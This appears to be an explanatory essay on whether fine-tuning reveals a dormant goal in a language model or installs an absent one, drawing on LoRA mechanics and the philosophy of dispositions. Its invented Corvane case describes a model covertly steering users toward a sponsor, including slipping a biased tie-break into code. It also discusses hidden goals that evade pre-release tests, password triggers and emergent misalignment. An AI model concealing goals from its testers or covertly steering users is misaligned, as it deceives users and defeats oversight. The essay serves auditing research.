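# Dormant goals and absent goals in fine-tuned language models

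## What is the dispute about?

A language model is a computer program that produces text, and its developers shape its behaviour by training it on examples. Most of this training happens once, but people with the right access can train the model further afterwards. Sometimes a few dozen more examples are enough to leave it pursuing a goal that nobody had seen in it before. Researchers disagree about what such a result shows. Some conclude that the model already had the goal in an inactive form, as a dormant goal, and that the further training only activated it. Others conclude that the model had no such goal and was only ready to acquire one.

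Whether a goal is dormant or absent matters in practice because a model with a dormant goal could pass its developer's pre-release tests and still act on the goal later, without further training. The same question arises about emergent misalignment, the broadly harmful behaviour that can appear after training on narrow harmful data such as insecure code.

### How training changes a model

A language model is a neural network, which is made of simple processing units arranged in layers. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that each connection between units has a strength, called its weight, and that training repeatedly adjusts the weights in response to examples. Once training stops, the weights are a fixed list of numbers. These numbers and the text the model receives determine the probability of each possible continuation. The leading models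 have more than a trillion parameters (the weights and some other learned numbers), according to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*.

Pre-training comes first and uses the most computing power. The network receives the opening of a document and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The training procedure then adjusts the network's weights to make the actual next token more probable. Developers repeat this over tens of trillions of tokens to produce a base model.

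A base model only continues text plausibly, so it is not yet an assistant. If a user types in a question, it may continue with another question, because questions in its training text often come in runs (*Who Put the I in AI?*, 2026). But continuing text well requires a lot of knowledge and skill. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives two examples. A model cannot reliably continue a worked multiplication without some grasp of how to multiply, and in a story about two former colleagues seeking the same job, the next sentence depends on what each of them wants. So a base model has some command of goals, and of how people with goals behave, before anyone has tried to give it a goal.

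A prompt is the text a model receives. It changes the model's output but not its weights, so its influence ends when it is removed. The effect can still be large. Developers have turned base models into rudimentary assistants by placing sample conversations before the user's request. Marks and colleagues describe one case that used fourteen such conversations.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on far less data than the original training. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a prompt with a desired reply, and training makes each token of the reply more probable given everything before it. The main alternative, reinforcement learning, rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Developers fine-tune on a large scale to turn a base model into a product, but their customers can do it with very few examples. OpenAI's *supervised fine tuning* guide sets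 a minimum of ten and recommends starting with fifty.

Much of this small-scale fine-tuning leaves the original weights untouched. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*, freezes them and trains a small set of added numbers called an adapter. The weights of a network sit in large rectangular tables, or matrices. Take one of them, *W*₀, with 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns, the width of OpenAI's model GPT-3. It holds about 151 million numbers, and full fine-tuning would adjust them all. LoRA instead adds a second table of the same size, and builds it by multiplying a tall, thin matrix *B* by a short, wide matrix *A*. Apart from a constant scaling factor, the new weights are:

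*W* = *W*₀ + *BA*

If *B* is one column wide and *A* is one row high, the pair has 24,576 numbers to train. The number of columns in *B* is the adapter's rank, and a rank of two would require twice as many numbers. *B* starts at zero, so *BA* is also zero and the model at first behaves exactly as it did before. After training, anyone who has the adapter can subtract *BA* to recover the original model. Across all of GPT-3, the trained numbers can be as little as 0.01 per cent of the total. Thinking Machines found that an adapter performs as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets.

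Storing the adapter in a separate file from the original model does not settle whether the goal was dormant in that model or absent from it. The adapter works only by adding to what the frozen weights compute, and its numbers would be meaningless if attached to an unrelated model. Any goal the fine-tuned model has therefore depends on both the adapter and the frozen weights.

### An invented case

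In a hypothetical case, Corvane is a large maker of household goods whose products and advertisements appear often in the text developers use to pre-train their models. A developer asks an ordinary assistant model 3,000 shopping questions and finds no preference for Corvane. Someone then fine-tunes the model on fifty short dialogues, in each of which a user asks about a kitchen appliance and the assistant recommends one made by Corvane.

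Afterwards the model recommends Corvane's kettles. It also does things that never appeared in the dialogues. A user planning a house move gets a checklist with Corvane storage boxes on it. A user who asks for a short story gets one in which the only working torch is a Corvane. When a programmer asks for code that sorts vacuum cleaners by price, the model adds a line that breaks ties in Corvane's favour.

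A goal, in a minimal sense, is a state of a system that steers its behaviour towards some outcome across varied circumstances, though people dispute what else a goal requires. Naming Corvane whenever kettles come up could be a verbal habit, but promoting its products through a checklist, a story and a line of code looks more like steering. If the model now has the goal of selling Corvane's products, the question is whether it already had that goal before the fifty dialogues.

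### Five possible answers

The goal may have been *active but unnoticed*. In that case, the model already favoured Corvane, either very slightly or where the developer had not looked, such as in Portuguese replies, and training strengthened this tendency.

Or the goal may have been *dormant*, meaning that the model had it but the conditions that would activate it were missing. Perhaps the model promotes Corvane only when the prompt indicates that nobody reviews its replies, and none of the 3,000 test questions indicated that.

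A subtler possibility is that the goal was *represented but not pursued*. The model could describe a Corvane salesperson, recognise one and write one's lines, but nothing in the system was trying to sell anything. Marks and colleagues distinguish a model from its personas, the characters it can simulate in text. They think it sensible to ascribe goals to a character in a story that a model generates, but much more doubtful to ascribe them to the model. On this view, the salesperson was one of a great many characters, and the fifty dialogues made it the model's default. This leaves open whether the goal, even now, belongs to the model or only to the character. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on whether a model has any agency beyond its characters, and do not settle on one.

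The goal may also have been *absent but readily acquired*. On this view, the model had information about Corvane's catalogue and could work recommendations into other kinds of text, but nothing tied these abilities to Corvane's sales until the training did. People who favour the "represented" answer can agree that the model did not yet have the goal, and some would call their view a special case of this one. But they think the goal was easy to learn because the model could draw on a ready-made character who had it, whereas this view credits general abilities that would have served almost any goal equally well.

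Last, the goal may have been *absent and hard to acquire*, so that only long training could have produced it. The invented case rules this out, since fifty dialogues were enough, but it is a useful contrast. Hu and colleagues imagine a task this demanding, in a different language from the pre-training text, and argue that retraining the whole model could certainly do better on it than a small adapter.

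Each answer leads one to expect something different of the model at some stage.

| Answer | Before the training | During the training | After the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active but unnoticed | A slight or local tilt towards Corvane, which a larger or better-aimed test would find | Steering rises from a level already above zero | The old tilt, stronger and in more places |
| Dormant | No tilt under ordinary prompts; full steering under some untested condition | Usually fast, and faster than for a rival firm about which the model has no goal | Steering that follows the goal's earlier shape, including parts the dialogues never showed |
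| Represented but pursued by nothing | No tilt, except where the prompt calls for a Corvane salesperson | Fast, and about as fast for any firm whose salespeople the model portrays equally well | Other traits of the character come along, such as patter and exaggeration |
| Absent but readily acquired | No tilt under any prompt that does not itself supply the goal | Fast, and about as fast for a comparable rival | Steering whose breadth depends on which fifty dialogues the trainer chose |
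| Absent and hard to acquire | No tilt under any prompt, and perhaps a poor imitation even on request | Slow, with many more examples or larger changes to the weights | After fifty dialogues, at most a habit of naming Corvane's kettles |

These are only tendencies. For example, a dormant goal might be so well suppressed that it takes a long time to bring out, and a character might lose its manner of speaking but keep its goal.

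### Why tests before the training leave the question open

The dormant, represented and readily acquired answers all predict that ordinary testing will show no sign of the goal. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) start from this difficulty in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. Two models can look identical to an auditor and still differ in some behaviour that arises only in contexts the auditor did not anticipate.

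Testing more ordinary questions is unlikely to reveal a dormant goal, because a dormant goal is one whose conditions are missing from ordinary use. If 3,000 questions produced no case of steering, the developer can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below about one in a thousand, but only for questions drawn from the same pool. Nobody can list all the other prompts, and Kane and colleagues note that a small change in a prompt can produce a large change in the response.

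If the developer does find a prompt that brings out the steering, what this shows depends on the prompt's wording. "You are a Corvane salesperson" will probably work, but it shows only that the model can play the part, because the prompt supplied the goal. A prompt that mentions only that nobody will review the reply supplies no such goal, so if the model reliably praised Corvane in response, dormancy would start to look likely. Prompts such as "remember who pays for this service" fall between the two, and it is debatable whether they trigger a goal or suggest one. Finding a prompt that works might therefore favour the dormant reading, but failing to find one is compatible with all three readings.

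Asking the model does not settle the dispute either. The people who train assistants shape their answers to such questions without checking them against the model's internal states. *Who Put the I in AI?* observes that nobody has the access needed to check. One would expect a sincere-sounding denial whichever reading is correct.

### Why speed is tempting evidence

That leaves the training itself, which used very little text. Fifty dialogues of 200 tokens each come to 10,000 tokens, at most a billionth of the ten trillion or more used in pre-training. It seems unlikely that so little text could create from nothing a goal that operates in checklists, stories and code, so most of the goal must have been there already.

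People have long reasoned this way about abilities. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) collect the usual evidence in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. A model can be adapted with a few examples, a few changed parameters, or a well-designed prompt that leaves the weights unchanged. Each finding suggests that the pre-trained model already contained most of the necessary information, and all three are cited by supporters of the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that models learn nearly all their knowledge and abilities in pre-training. Hu and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from their adapters, which they thought amplified features that the model had learned in pre-training but had not emphasised. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) frames the general question as whether fine-tuning surfaces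 latent capabilities (elicitation) or imparts new ones (teaching). Kane and colleagues extend the idea from what a model can do to what it tends to do, and propose that ease of learning can reveal a hidden behaviour.

The weak step is the inference from "most of it was there" to "the goal was there". A salesperson who leaves another firm to join Corvane on Monday might be recommending its kettles to customers, friends and strangers by Tuesday. Nobody would infer that the salesperson had a dormant goal of promoting Corvane, because the skills were already there and the new job supplied the goal. But an agent whom Corvane had planted at the other firm and then called back would start just as quickly.

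The small size of an adapter also doesn't show that training only activated a goal the model already had. Even a rank-one adapter for a model with eight billion parameters has about three million parameters, by Thinking Machines' count. For 10,000 tokens of dialogue, that is about 300 parameters per token, which is ample room to store something new. The speed of training also means little without a comparison. If fifty dialogues praising Corvane's closest rival would have worked just as well, the success of the Corvane dialogues is no reason to think that Corvane had any special status in the model before training.

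## How does having an attitude differ from being ready to acquire one?

The planted agent already aimed to promote Corvane before the call came, while the new recruit was only ready to adopt that aim. Philosophers have discussed this kind of difference since Aristotle, mostly with regard to knowledge and belief.

### Aristotle's two kinds of potential

In *De Anima*, a treatise on living things and their capacities, Aristotle describes three people who know grammar in different senses. The first has never studied it and counts as a knower only because human beings can learn it. The second has learned it and is not using it, but could do so at will if nothing interfered. The third is using it now to recognise a particular letter A.

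The untaught person and the idle grammarian are both potential knowers. To become an actual knower, the untaught person needs teaching, which replaces ignorance with knowledge. The grammarian only has to start using knowledge they already have, and Aristotle doubts that this counts as alteration.

A model with a dormant goal already has that goal, much as people still know grammar when they aren't using it. If the goal is absent, the model lacks it even if it could acquire it quickly, just as a quick student doesn't know grammar before learning it.

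### Dispositional beliefs and dispositions to believe

The classification gets harder when the learning takes only a moment's thought. The American philosopher Robert Audi discussed such cases in his 1994 paper "Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe".

At any given moment, people are not thinking about most of what they believe. One Gifford lecturer has believed for many years that Rome dates from 753 BC, but has not been thinking about it all that time. Philosophers call such a belief dispositional, and call it occurrent while the person is thinking about it. A belief can also guide action without coming to mind. Paterson (2018), in *Doxastic Dispositions*, imagines a woman who knocks a glass from a cupboard and catches it without thinking, because she believes it is precious.

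Suppose someone asks Mary whether she is less than eighteen feet tall, and she immediately says yes. The philosopher William Lycan, who gave this example, held that she had tacitly believed it all along. But Mary would agree just as quickly that she is less than nineteen feet tall, or twenty, and so on without end. Paterson objects that if a ready answer were enough for belief, Mary would have infinitely many beliefs about her height.

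Paterson follows Audi in concluding that Mary had no belief about whether she was under eighteen feet tall until the question came up. She had only a disposition to believe it. She knew that she was under six feet tall, and the question led her to form the further belief. Audi grants that an earlier belief is the most obvious explanation of a quick answer, but denies that it is the best one.

Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Rational Belief*, a review of Audi's collected papers, explains that a dispositional belief differs from a disposition to believe partly in how a person gets to the proposition. Someone with the belief retrieves it from memory, whereas someone with only the disposition has to form the belief first. Audi also distinguishes a disposition to believe from a mere capacity to believe. Someone with the disposition already has a causal basis for the belief, so they need only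 think of the proposition to believe it. Someone who has never studied chemistry is capable of believing that table salt contains chlorine, but won't come to believe it just by thinking of it.

Audi describes a disposition by its realization conditions, which are the circumstances that bring it out, and its constitutive manifestations, which are the behaviour that makes it the disposition it is. Byerly (2012), in *Faith as an Epistemic Disposition*, gives the example of a fragile glass, where a certain amount of pressure is a realization condition and shattering is the manifestation. A dispositional belief comes out in what a person says, does and infers, while a disposition to believe comes out when the person acquires a belief. Both are real features of a person, so someone who denies that Mary already had the belief can still accept that something about her before the question explains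 her answer.

Retrieving a belief is clearly different from forming one if the mind stores each belief separately, like cards in a filing cabinet, but the difference is less clear if it doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) considers someone who knows that there are eight planets, and who would therefore agree that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on. If this knowledge takes the form of a mental map of the solar system, the map already represents all these facts, and reading one of them off could count as either retrieval or formation. Some philosophers say that a person implicitly believes whatever follows quickly from their explicit beliefs, but quickness is a matter of degree, so this draws no sharp line either. Language models are not known to store goals as separate entries, since training spreads what they learn across a vast number of weights,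 so nobody can look up an entry to find out whether a goal was already there.

### From beliefs to goals

Goals are more like desires than beliefs. According to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls action-based theories, to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. On this view, a standing desire leads to action when the person learns of a way to satisfy it. For example, someone who has long wanted to see Venice books a cheap flight there after hearing about it. A friend with no interest in Venice hears about the same flight and does nothing, though a week of looking at paintings of the canals might make the friend want to go.

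Mary formed a new belief about her height just by thinking about it, but people do not usually form a desire to go to Venice just by thinking about Venice. The news of the flight distinguishes the two friends because it gives them a way to get there but no reason to want to go.

The same test works for the Corvane model. Suppose the programmer who wants vacuum cleaners sorted by price mentions in passing that customers usually buy whichever product comes first. A model that already has the goal has learned a way to advance it, so it should tend to put Corvane first when prices tie. A model that is only ready to acquire the goal should show no such tendency, because nothing in the remark would cause it to acquire the goal.

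Desires can also grow out of other desires. An employee who wants above all to please the firm will want to sell kettles as soon as he learns that the firm makes them. This desire is new, but like Mary's belief, it forms at once because its basis was already there. A language model might likewise have a general aim of serving whoever seems to be in charge, and fifty training dialogues in which the assistant always recommends Corvane might indicate that Corvane is in charge. The goal of selling Corvane's products would then be new, not dormant, but the model would already have had the broader goal, and training would have given that goal a new application.

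### Abilities to acquire abilities

A higher-order disposition is a disposition to acquire or lose another disposition. Paterson's example is a pair of glasses whose lenses darken in sunlight. Indoors, the lenses lack the disposition to reflect light as dark lenses do, but they are disposed to acquire it when the sun reaches them. Similarly, a model can lack a goal but be disposed to acquire it readily when trained.

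Human talent has the same structure. In *Talent dispositionalism*, Robb (2020) analyses a talent as an ability to acquire an ability, also called an iterated ability. On this account, a person has a talent for a skill if she is generally disposed to develop and maintain it excellently when she tries. A five-year-old who plays the piano no better than average may still have a talent for it, because the talent lies in how she learns.

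Robb distinguishes talent from mere potential. Two legs and good coordination give a person the potential to play football, but not a disposition to play it. Talents are also specific. A person's vocal control might suit both singing and rousing political speeches, yet they might have a talent only for singing.

According to Robb, talented people differ from others in needing comparatively little effort, practice and support to reach a given standard. So a model that acquired one goal much faster than other goals of the same kind might have started with only something like a talent for it, such as a vivid grasp of how a Corvane salesperson talks and thinks.

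### Locke, Leibniz and the triviality objection

John Locke and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz disagreed about a version of this problem, in an argument over whether people are born with any knowledge. Defenders of innate ideas claimed that certain principles, such as the principle that nothing can both be and not be, are in everyone's mind from birth. Locke replied in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689) that infants plainly have no thought of them. If the defenders meant only that infants can come to know these principles, Locke argued, then every truth that anyone ever learns is innate, and the word no longer distinguishes a special kind of knowledge.

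The same objection applies to dormant goals. Suppose a model has a dormant goal whenever brief training would lead it to pursue that goal. Fifty dialogues made the model in the invented case promote Corvane, but fifty others could presumably have made it promote Corvane's closest rival, or warn customers against both firms. By this standard, the model had all of those goals from the start, along with any others that equally brief training could instil. The conflict between them is not absurd in itself, since people sometimes have conflicting desires, but "it has a dormant goal of selling Corvane's kettles" would be true of nearly every capable model, and would stay true if almost any other goal were substituted.

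Leibniz answered Locke in *New Essays on Human Understanding*, written in the early 1700s and published posthumously. He compared the mind to a block of marble. A sculptor could carve any figure from a uniform block, so the block contains Hercules no more than any other figure. But if the veins in the marble marked out Hercules rather than other figures, Hercules would in a sense be innate in the block, even though someone would still have to work to expose the veins.

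This does answer the charge of triviality. A veined mind is more disposed to acquire some truths than others, and a model could likewise be more disposed to acquire some goals. Training it to promote Corvane would then go faster or further than training it to promote a comparable rival. Most goals would have no such advantage, so a disposition to acquire this one would be a distinctive fact about the model.

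But a block whose veins trace the outline of Hercules is not yet a statue. Leibniz's reply establishes that readiness can be specific, but Robb's talented singer is specifically ready too, so specific readiness is not enough to show that a model already has a goal. The model's readiness may also have nothing to do with goals. Corvane's products appear often in the pre-training text, so the model might learn more easily from dialogues about them only because it already predicts the product names well.

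Leibniz required more of an innate tendency than a favoured outcome. He held that some activity always accompanies it, though often too faintly for anyone to notice. Locke argued against innate knowledge, but he accepted that people have an innate desire for happiness and an innate aversion to misery, which constantly influence what they do. Both philosophers therefore expected an innate motive to have effects already. By that standard, a goal could be active without being noticed, but it would rarely be dormant.

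The standard seems too strict, because a planted agent can go years without doing anything for Corvane. All that time, the agent is ready to act on a signal without needing to be persuaded. Whether a goal is dormant thus depends on whether its trigger activates a goal that already exists or creates a new one.

### The electro-fink

Many philosophers once held that an object is disposed to respond to a stimulus in some way if and only if it would respond that way if the stimulus occurred. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) calls this the simple conditional analysis. On this view, a glass is disposed to break when struck if and only if it would break if someone struck it. Anyone who argues that a model has a goal because it would pursue that goal if trained is reasoning in the same way.

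In 1994 the philosopher C. B. Martin published a counterexample. A wire is live if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. In Martin's example, a dead wire is connected to an electro-fink, a device that senses when a conductor is about to touch the wire and makes the wire live before contact. When the conductor then touches the wire, current flows.

So even while nothing is near the wire, it would conduct if a conductor touched it, although it is dead at the time. The test comes out positive only because the device gives the wire the disposition to conduct at the moment of testing. The device can also work in reverse. Attached to a live wire, it makes the wire dead whenever a conductor touches it, so testing never reveals the disposition the wire has the rest of the time.

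Fine-tuning looks much like an electro-fink, a device that makes a dead wire live when someone tests it. The model before training corresponds to the dead wire. A researcher who wants to know whether the model has a goal trains it and watches what it does, but training changes the weights, on which all the model's dispositions depend. A positive result is what one would expect if the training had put the goal there.

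David Lewis proposed a repair to the simple analysis in 1997. On his account, the object must have some intrinsic property, roughly one that does not depend on its surroundings. If the stimulus occurred and the object kept that property for long enough, the two together would cause the response. The dead wire fails this test because touching it produces no current as long as its internal structure stays the same. By the same reasoning, a model has a goal before training only if some stimulus would lead it to pursue that goal while it kept its original weights. A prompt can be such a stimulus because it leaves the weights alone, but full fine-tuning can't because it changes them.

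Low-rank adaptation is a harder case because it leaves the original weights frozen, so someone could argue that the model keeps its intrinsic basis and that the adapter is only an unusual stimulus. On that view, any goal an adapter could produce would pass Lewis's test, and the triviality objection would apply again.

Lewis gives the example of a styrofoam dish that makes a distinctive sound when struck. A bystander who hates styrofoam hears the sound and tears the dish apart. The dish's structure contributes to its destruction by producing the sound, but the dish is not fragile. Lewis explained that fragile things break through a direct and standard process, which does not include an angry bystander. Similarly, the frozen weights can contribute to everything an adapted model does without having contained the model's goal.

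Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen defend the simple analysis by rejecting the usual description of such cases. On their approach, the wire is disposed to conduct when touched, as long as the device is connected. It lacks a disposition to conduct when touched in the absence of the device. For language models, this would make goals depend on who is ready to train them. Two copies of the same weights, one in Corvane's marketing department and one in a university, could have different goals before anyone had trained either. That is hard to accept as a claim about the weights. It is more plausible for a larger system in which using the model automatically triggers further training, because the training mechanism is then part of what the developer is testing.

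### Triggers that change their object

The best reply in defense of dormant goals is that many ordinary triggers also alter the thing they act on. A blow bends a glass and starts cracks in it before it breaks. Striking a match heats the head and sets off chemical changes before there is a flame. Glass is still fragile, and matches are still flammable. So fine-tuning is not an electro-fink merely because it alters the weights.

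The reply is correct but incomplete. The difference is whether the alteration works through the existing basis of the disposition or installs that basis. The structure that makes a glass fragile is already there when the blow lands, and it explains why the cracks spread. The dead wire has no comparable structure until the device acts. Permanence does not mark the difference, since a broken glass stays broken, whereas anyone can remove an adapter. Physicists can distinguish the glass from the wire, but nobody has an equally good account of which features of a model's weights would be the basis of a goal.

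A more usable distinction depends on whether the goal's direction comes from the training dialogues or from the model. If replacing Corvane's name with a rival's in the dialogues would make the model promote the rival, then the dialogues determine which goal it ends up with, much as Martin's device determines whether the wire is live. But if the fifty dialogues were about train timetables and mentioned no products, and the model still consistently promoted Corvane after training, the direction would have come from the model. The training would then resemble the call to the planted agent, which might be a harmless phrase.

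Even that result would not prove that the model already had the goal of promoting Corvane. Sunlight doesn't specify that the lenses should be dark, yet it gives them a disposition they lacked indoors. Similarly, a model might lack the goal but be in a state where almost any further training would produce it. The original weights would still have determined which goal the model acquired.

Training can also remove an obstacle to a disposition the model already has. Philosophers say that something masks a disposition if it stops the disposition from showing without taking it away, as packing material does for a fragile glass. Masks are common. *Teleological Dispositions* cites an example from the philosopher Michael Fara, who is disposed to fall asleep when tired but sometimes can't because of street noise. If a model had a Corvane goal and earlier training had only masked it, later training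 that removed the mask would reveal it. The same training procedure can therefore install a goal in one model and reveal an existing goal in another.

Saying that a model has a dormant goal if it would pursue that goal under normal conditions, or if nothing interfered, may not resolve all these complications. *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions* argues that such clauses tend to be either vague or circular. They do not settle which cases count unless they are explained, and once explained they risk coming to mean "conditions in which nothing stops the disposition from showing itself", which presupposes the disposition in question.

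Anyone who claims that a goal is dormant should therefore be able to name the missing conditions without mentioning the goal. "When the prompt indicates that nobody reviews the replies" meets this requirement. "When something awakens its loyalty to Corvane" fails because it mentions the loyalty. "After training on fifty dialogues that recommend Corvane" is specific enough, but the training it describes already favors Corvane, as the goal does.

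Conditions can also be very narrow. *Teleological Dispositions* describes a concrete block that withstands any blow from a sledgehammer unless the blow lands on exactly the right spot with exactly the right force. The block could shatter, but it is not disposed to shatter when struck. A model that praises Corvane's kettles only in response to one freakish string of characters seems to be a similar case. A password planted in the model would be just as narrow a trigger, but if it led the model to favour Corvane in checklists, stories and code, it would be natural to say that the goal had been dormant. The cases differ because the freakish string produces a single odd reply, while the password produces sustained steering towards an outcome.

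## What must be true of a model, or of a character it plays, for it to have a goal?

Steering towards an outcome might be all there is to having a goal, or it might only be a sign of one. Philosophers disagree about this even for people. Their accounts also lead to different conclusions about the assistant model in the invented case, which showed no preference for Corvane when answering 3,000 shopping questions but promoted Corvane's products after fifty dialogues.

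### Goals as the best explanation of behaviour

Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. The system doesn't need to be conscious or have any particular internal state. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, judge such explanations by their accuracy, power and tractability. A powerful explanation yields predictions in many circumstances that people can specify independently, and a tractable one yields them without much work. "The apple fell because it wanted to reach the ground" has no power, since nobody can tell when an apple wants to fall except by watching it fall. If a person desires coffee, we can predict that they will stop after a few cups and may want more the next day. Atomic physics might predict this more accurately,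 but nobody could do the calculation.

Lederman and Mahowald think interpretationists can make a similar case for language models. Suppose a user tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history, and the model then writes that Lu teaches students and reads French. An explanation in terms of weights and training data would be correct but unusable. "The model believes that Lu is a French history professor" is easy to use and predicts much of the output.

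Before the fifty dialogues, the hypothesis that the assistant wants to sell Corvane's products explains nothing, since it predicts a tilt in the 3,000 answers and there was none. After the dialogues, it predicts the storage boxes in the checklist, the torch in the story and the tie-break in the code. An interpretationist would therefore conclude that the model lacked the goal before the dialogues and had it afterwards, unless some untested circumstance would have brought it out earlier. If the model would always have promoted Corvane when nobody was going to review its replies, the hypothesis would have had some predictive power even before the dialogues, because anyone can specify that circumstance without mentioning Corvane. So interpretationists can accept dormant goals, but only as facts about what the model would do in other circumstances.

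One complaint about this view is that it makes goals too easy to have. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, ascribes quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires to the systems that people converse with. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, could then be said to quasi-desire to know more about its users, though it seems to differ in kind from a language model. Lederman and Mahowald argue that treating ELIZA as a lookup table predicts its behaviour, including its mistakes, better than ascribing the desire does, so the desire is not the best explanation.

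Instability is a harder problem, because a model's behaviour is so sensitive to the wording of its prompt that a single goal can't easily explain it. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider this potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. They suggest two replies. Each conversation may produce a separate agent, so that an agent playing chess wants to win and has no interest in the poetry another agent wrote yesterday. Or a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain all the varied behaviour.

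Both replies affect whether a Corvane goal can be dormant. If every conversation has its own agent, no single agent keeps the goal through the conversations where it doesn't show. If a stable desire to please drives all of the model's behavior, the fifty dialogues may only have changed the model's view of what pleases people.

Goldstein and Levinstein find better evidence of goals in coding agents, which are models that write, test and repair software over many steps. The goal we would naturally attribute to such an agent, meeting the user's specification, comes from the user's prompt, and current agents carry nothing over from one session to the next. The Corvane goal differs in that no user asks the retrained model to sell anything.

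### Goals as clusters of dispositions

Dispositionalists identify a mental state with a set of tendencies. Action-based theories of desire, for example, define a desire by the actions it leads to. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2002) develops a looser version, in which a person believes something if she matches the dispositions people associate with that belief closely enough. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge will tend to say so, look there when she wants a beer, and feel surprised if the fridge is empty. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient. Schwitzgebel thinks personality traits work in much the same way, and extends the idea to desires.

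The corresponding cluster of tendencies for wanting to sell Corvane's products might include recommending them, mentioning them where they are barely relevant, choosing them when the options are otherwise equal, and using new ways to sell them that arise. The model showed none of these tendencies before the training and most of them afterwards.

Schwitzgebel focuses mainly on cases between having a belief and lacking it. In one example, Geraldine sincerely tells a friend that her teenage son doesn't smoke marijuana. Yet she becomes suspicious when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes, and in some moods she would tell her therapist that he does smoke it. Schwitzgebel argues that a full description of her dispositions leaves no further fact about what she really believes.

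The same could be true of a goal. Suppose that before the fifty dialogues the model gave neutral shopping advice, but usually chose Corvane when a story needed a brand name and listed Corvane's products first when order did not matter. As with Geraldine's belief, there could be no yes-or-no answer to whether the model already had the goal, even for someone who knew everything about its behaviour. Training might also take a model through such a stage. Schwitzgebel notes that children acquiring a new ability often pass through a period when they can use it only with prompting.

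Failing to act on a belief is not always evidence against having it. Joe knows there is beer in his fridge, but he is stingy and keeps quiet about it when a thirsty guest arrives. Schwitzgebel would excuse Joe's silence because its explanation is consistent with the belief and Joe would still act on the belief in most other circumstances. A model that stays neutral only when somebody may review its reply resembles Joe. But when a goal is dormant, the model's behaviour needs an excuse in almost every ordinary conversation, and the more excuses it needs, the less closely it matches the behaviour expected of a model with that goal.

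The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised this kind of problem with his "super-spartans", who feel pain but show hardly any of the usual behaviour. Schwitzgebel replies that they still have the relevant dispositions to feel and think, and a good excuse for not showing them. This reply helps less with language models, because nobody has established that they feel anything. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) distinguishes wide dispositionalism, which counts dispositions to have experiences, from narrow dispositionalism, which does not. On a wide account, a model without experiences could have only some of the dispositions involved in wanting something. On a narrow account, a model that perfectly concealed a goal would differ from a model without one only in how it reasons and plans, and researchers would have to look for that difference inside the network.

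It can also be unclear whether behaviour reveals a goal or a belief, because behaviour depends on both. Schwitzgebel discusses Roderick Chisholm's example of Geronimo, who believes that his aunt will soon arrive at the railway terminal but will go there only if he also wants to meet her. The fifty dialogues might likewise have taught the model that Corvane makes excellent products without changing its goal of helping shoppers, and much of its new behaviour would be consistent with that. A user could test this by telling the model that inspectors have found Corvane's kettles to be dangerous. A helpful model with a mistaken belief should stop recommending the kettles, while a model with the goal of selling them should look for a reason to keep recommending them.

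### Goals as internal representations

Representationalists, such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, think that a mental state requires an internal representation with the right causal role. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models have representations. One of their examples is a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers trained probes, small classifiers that take the network's internal activity as input, to identify whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probes had an error rate of 1.7 per cent.

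Before anyone trained it on the fifty dialogues, the assistant could therefore quite plausibly represent a customer buying a Corvane kettle. But that representation would count as a desire only if it guided the system towards making the sale happen.

Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a model's standing representations would be in its weights, and its occurrent ones in its activations, the temporary numbers it computes while processing a prompt. Their suggestion is about beliefs, but it extends naturally to goals. If the goal was dormant, the original weights already contained a mechanism that, given the right prompt, would represent Corvane's sales and steer the reply towards them. If the goal was absent, the weights contained the parts of such a mechanism but did not connect them in this way.

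Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, doubt that even an explicit internal objective would determine a system's goal. They imagine a hospital planning system in which a language model proposes many plans for an operation and a classifier selects the one it rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. Generating more plans would turn up ones that exploit flaws in the classifier, perhaps by having staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate, rather than cunning ways to avoid lawsuits, such as blackmailing the administrators.

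A representationalist can accept this example. The classifier only picks among plans that another component has produced, so it doesn't help form plans as a desire does. Still, the example shows that researchers might find a representation of Corvane's sales that affects the model's output and yet is not a goal. A representation that guides behaviour only under certain wordings may also not count as a desire. Goldstein and Levinstein nevertheless expect representationalists to have an easier time than interpretationists, because researchers have complete access to a network's internal states.

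### Goals as descriptions of behaviour

Belrose and Pope reject what they call goal realism, the view that goals are explanatorily fundamental and produce behaviour. An extreme version holds that an AI system has a "goal slot" separate from the machinery that achieves goals, so that changing the slot's contents would redirect that machinery. They favour goal reductionism, the view that a system learns many heuristics that different contexts activate, and that people use the word "goal" to summarise the resulting pattern.

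The essay mainly attacks one argument for expecting AI systems to scheme against their developers. Belrose later explained that the section on goals was a fallback for readers whom the main objection had not persuaded. But if reductionism is true, the model never had a goal slot to inspect, and the question about Corvane changes. Asking whether the goal was there before the training can only mean asking whether the model would have behaved in the relevant way under some condition.

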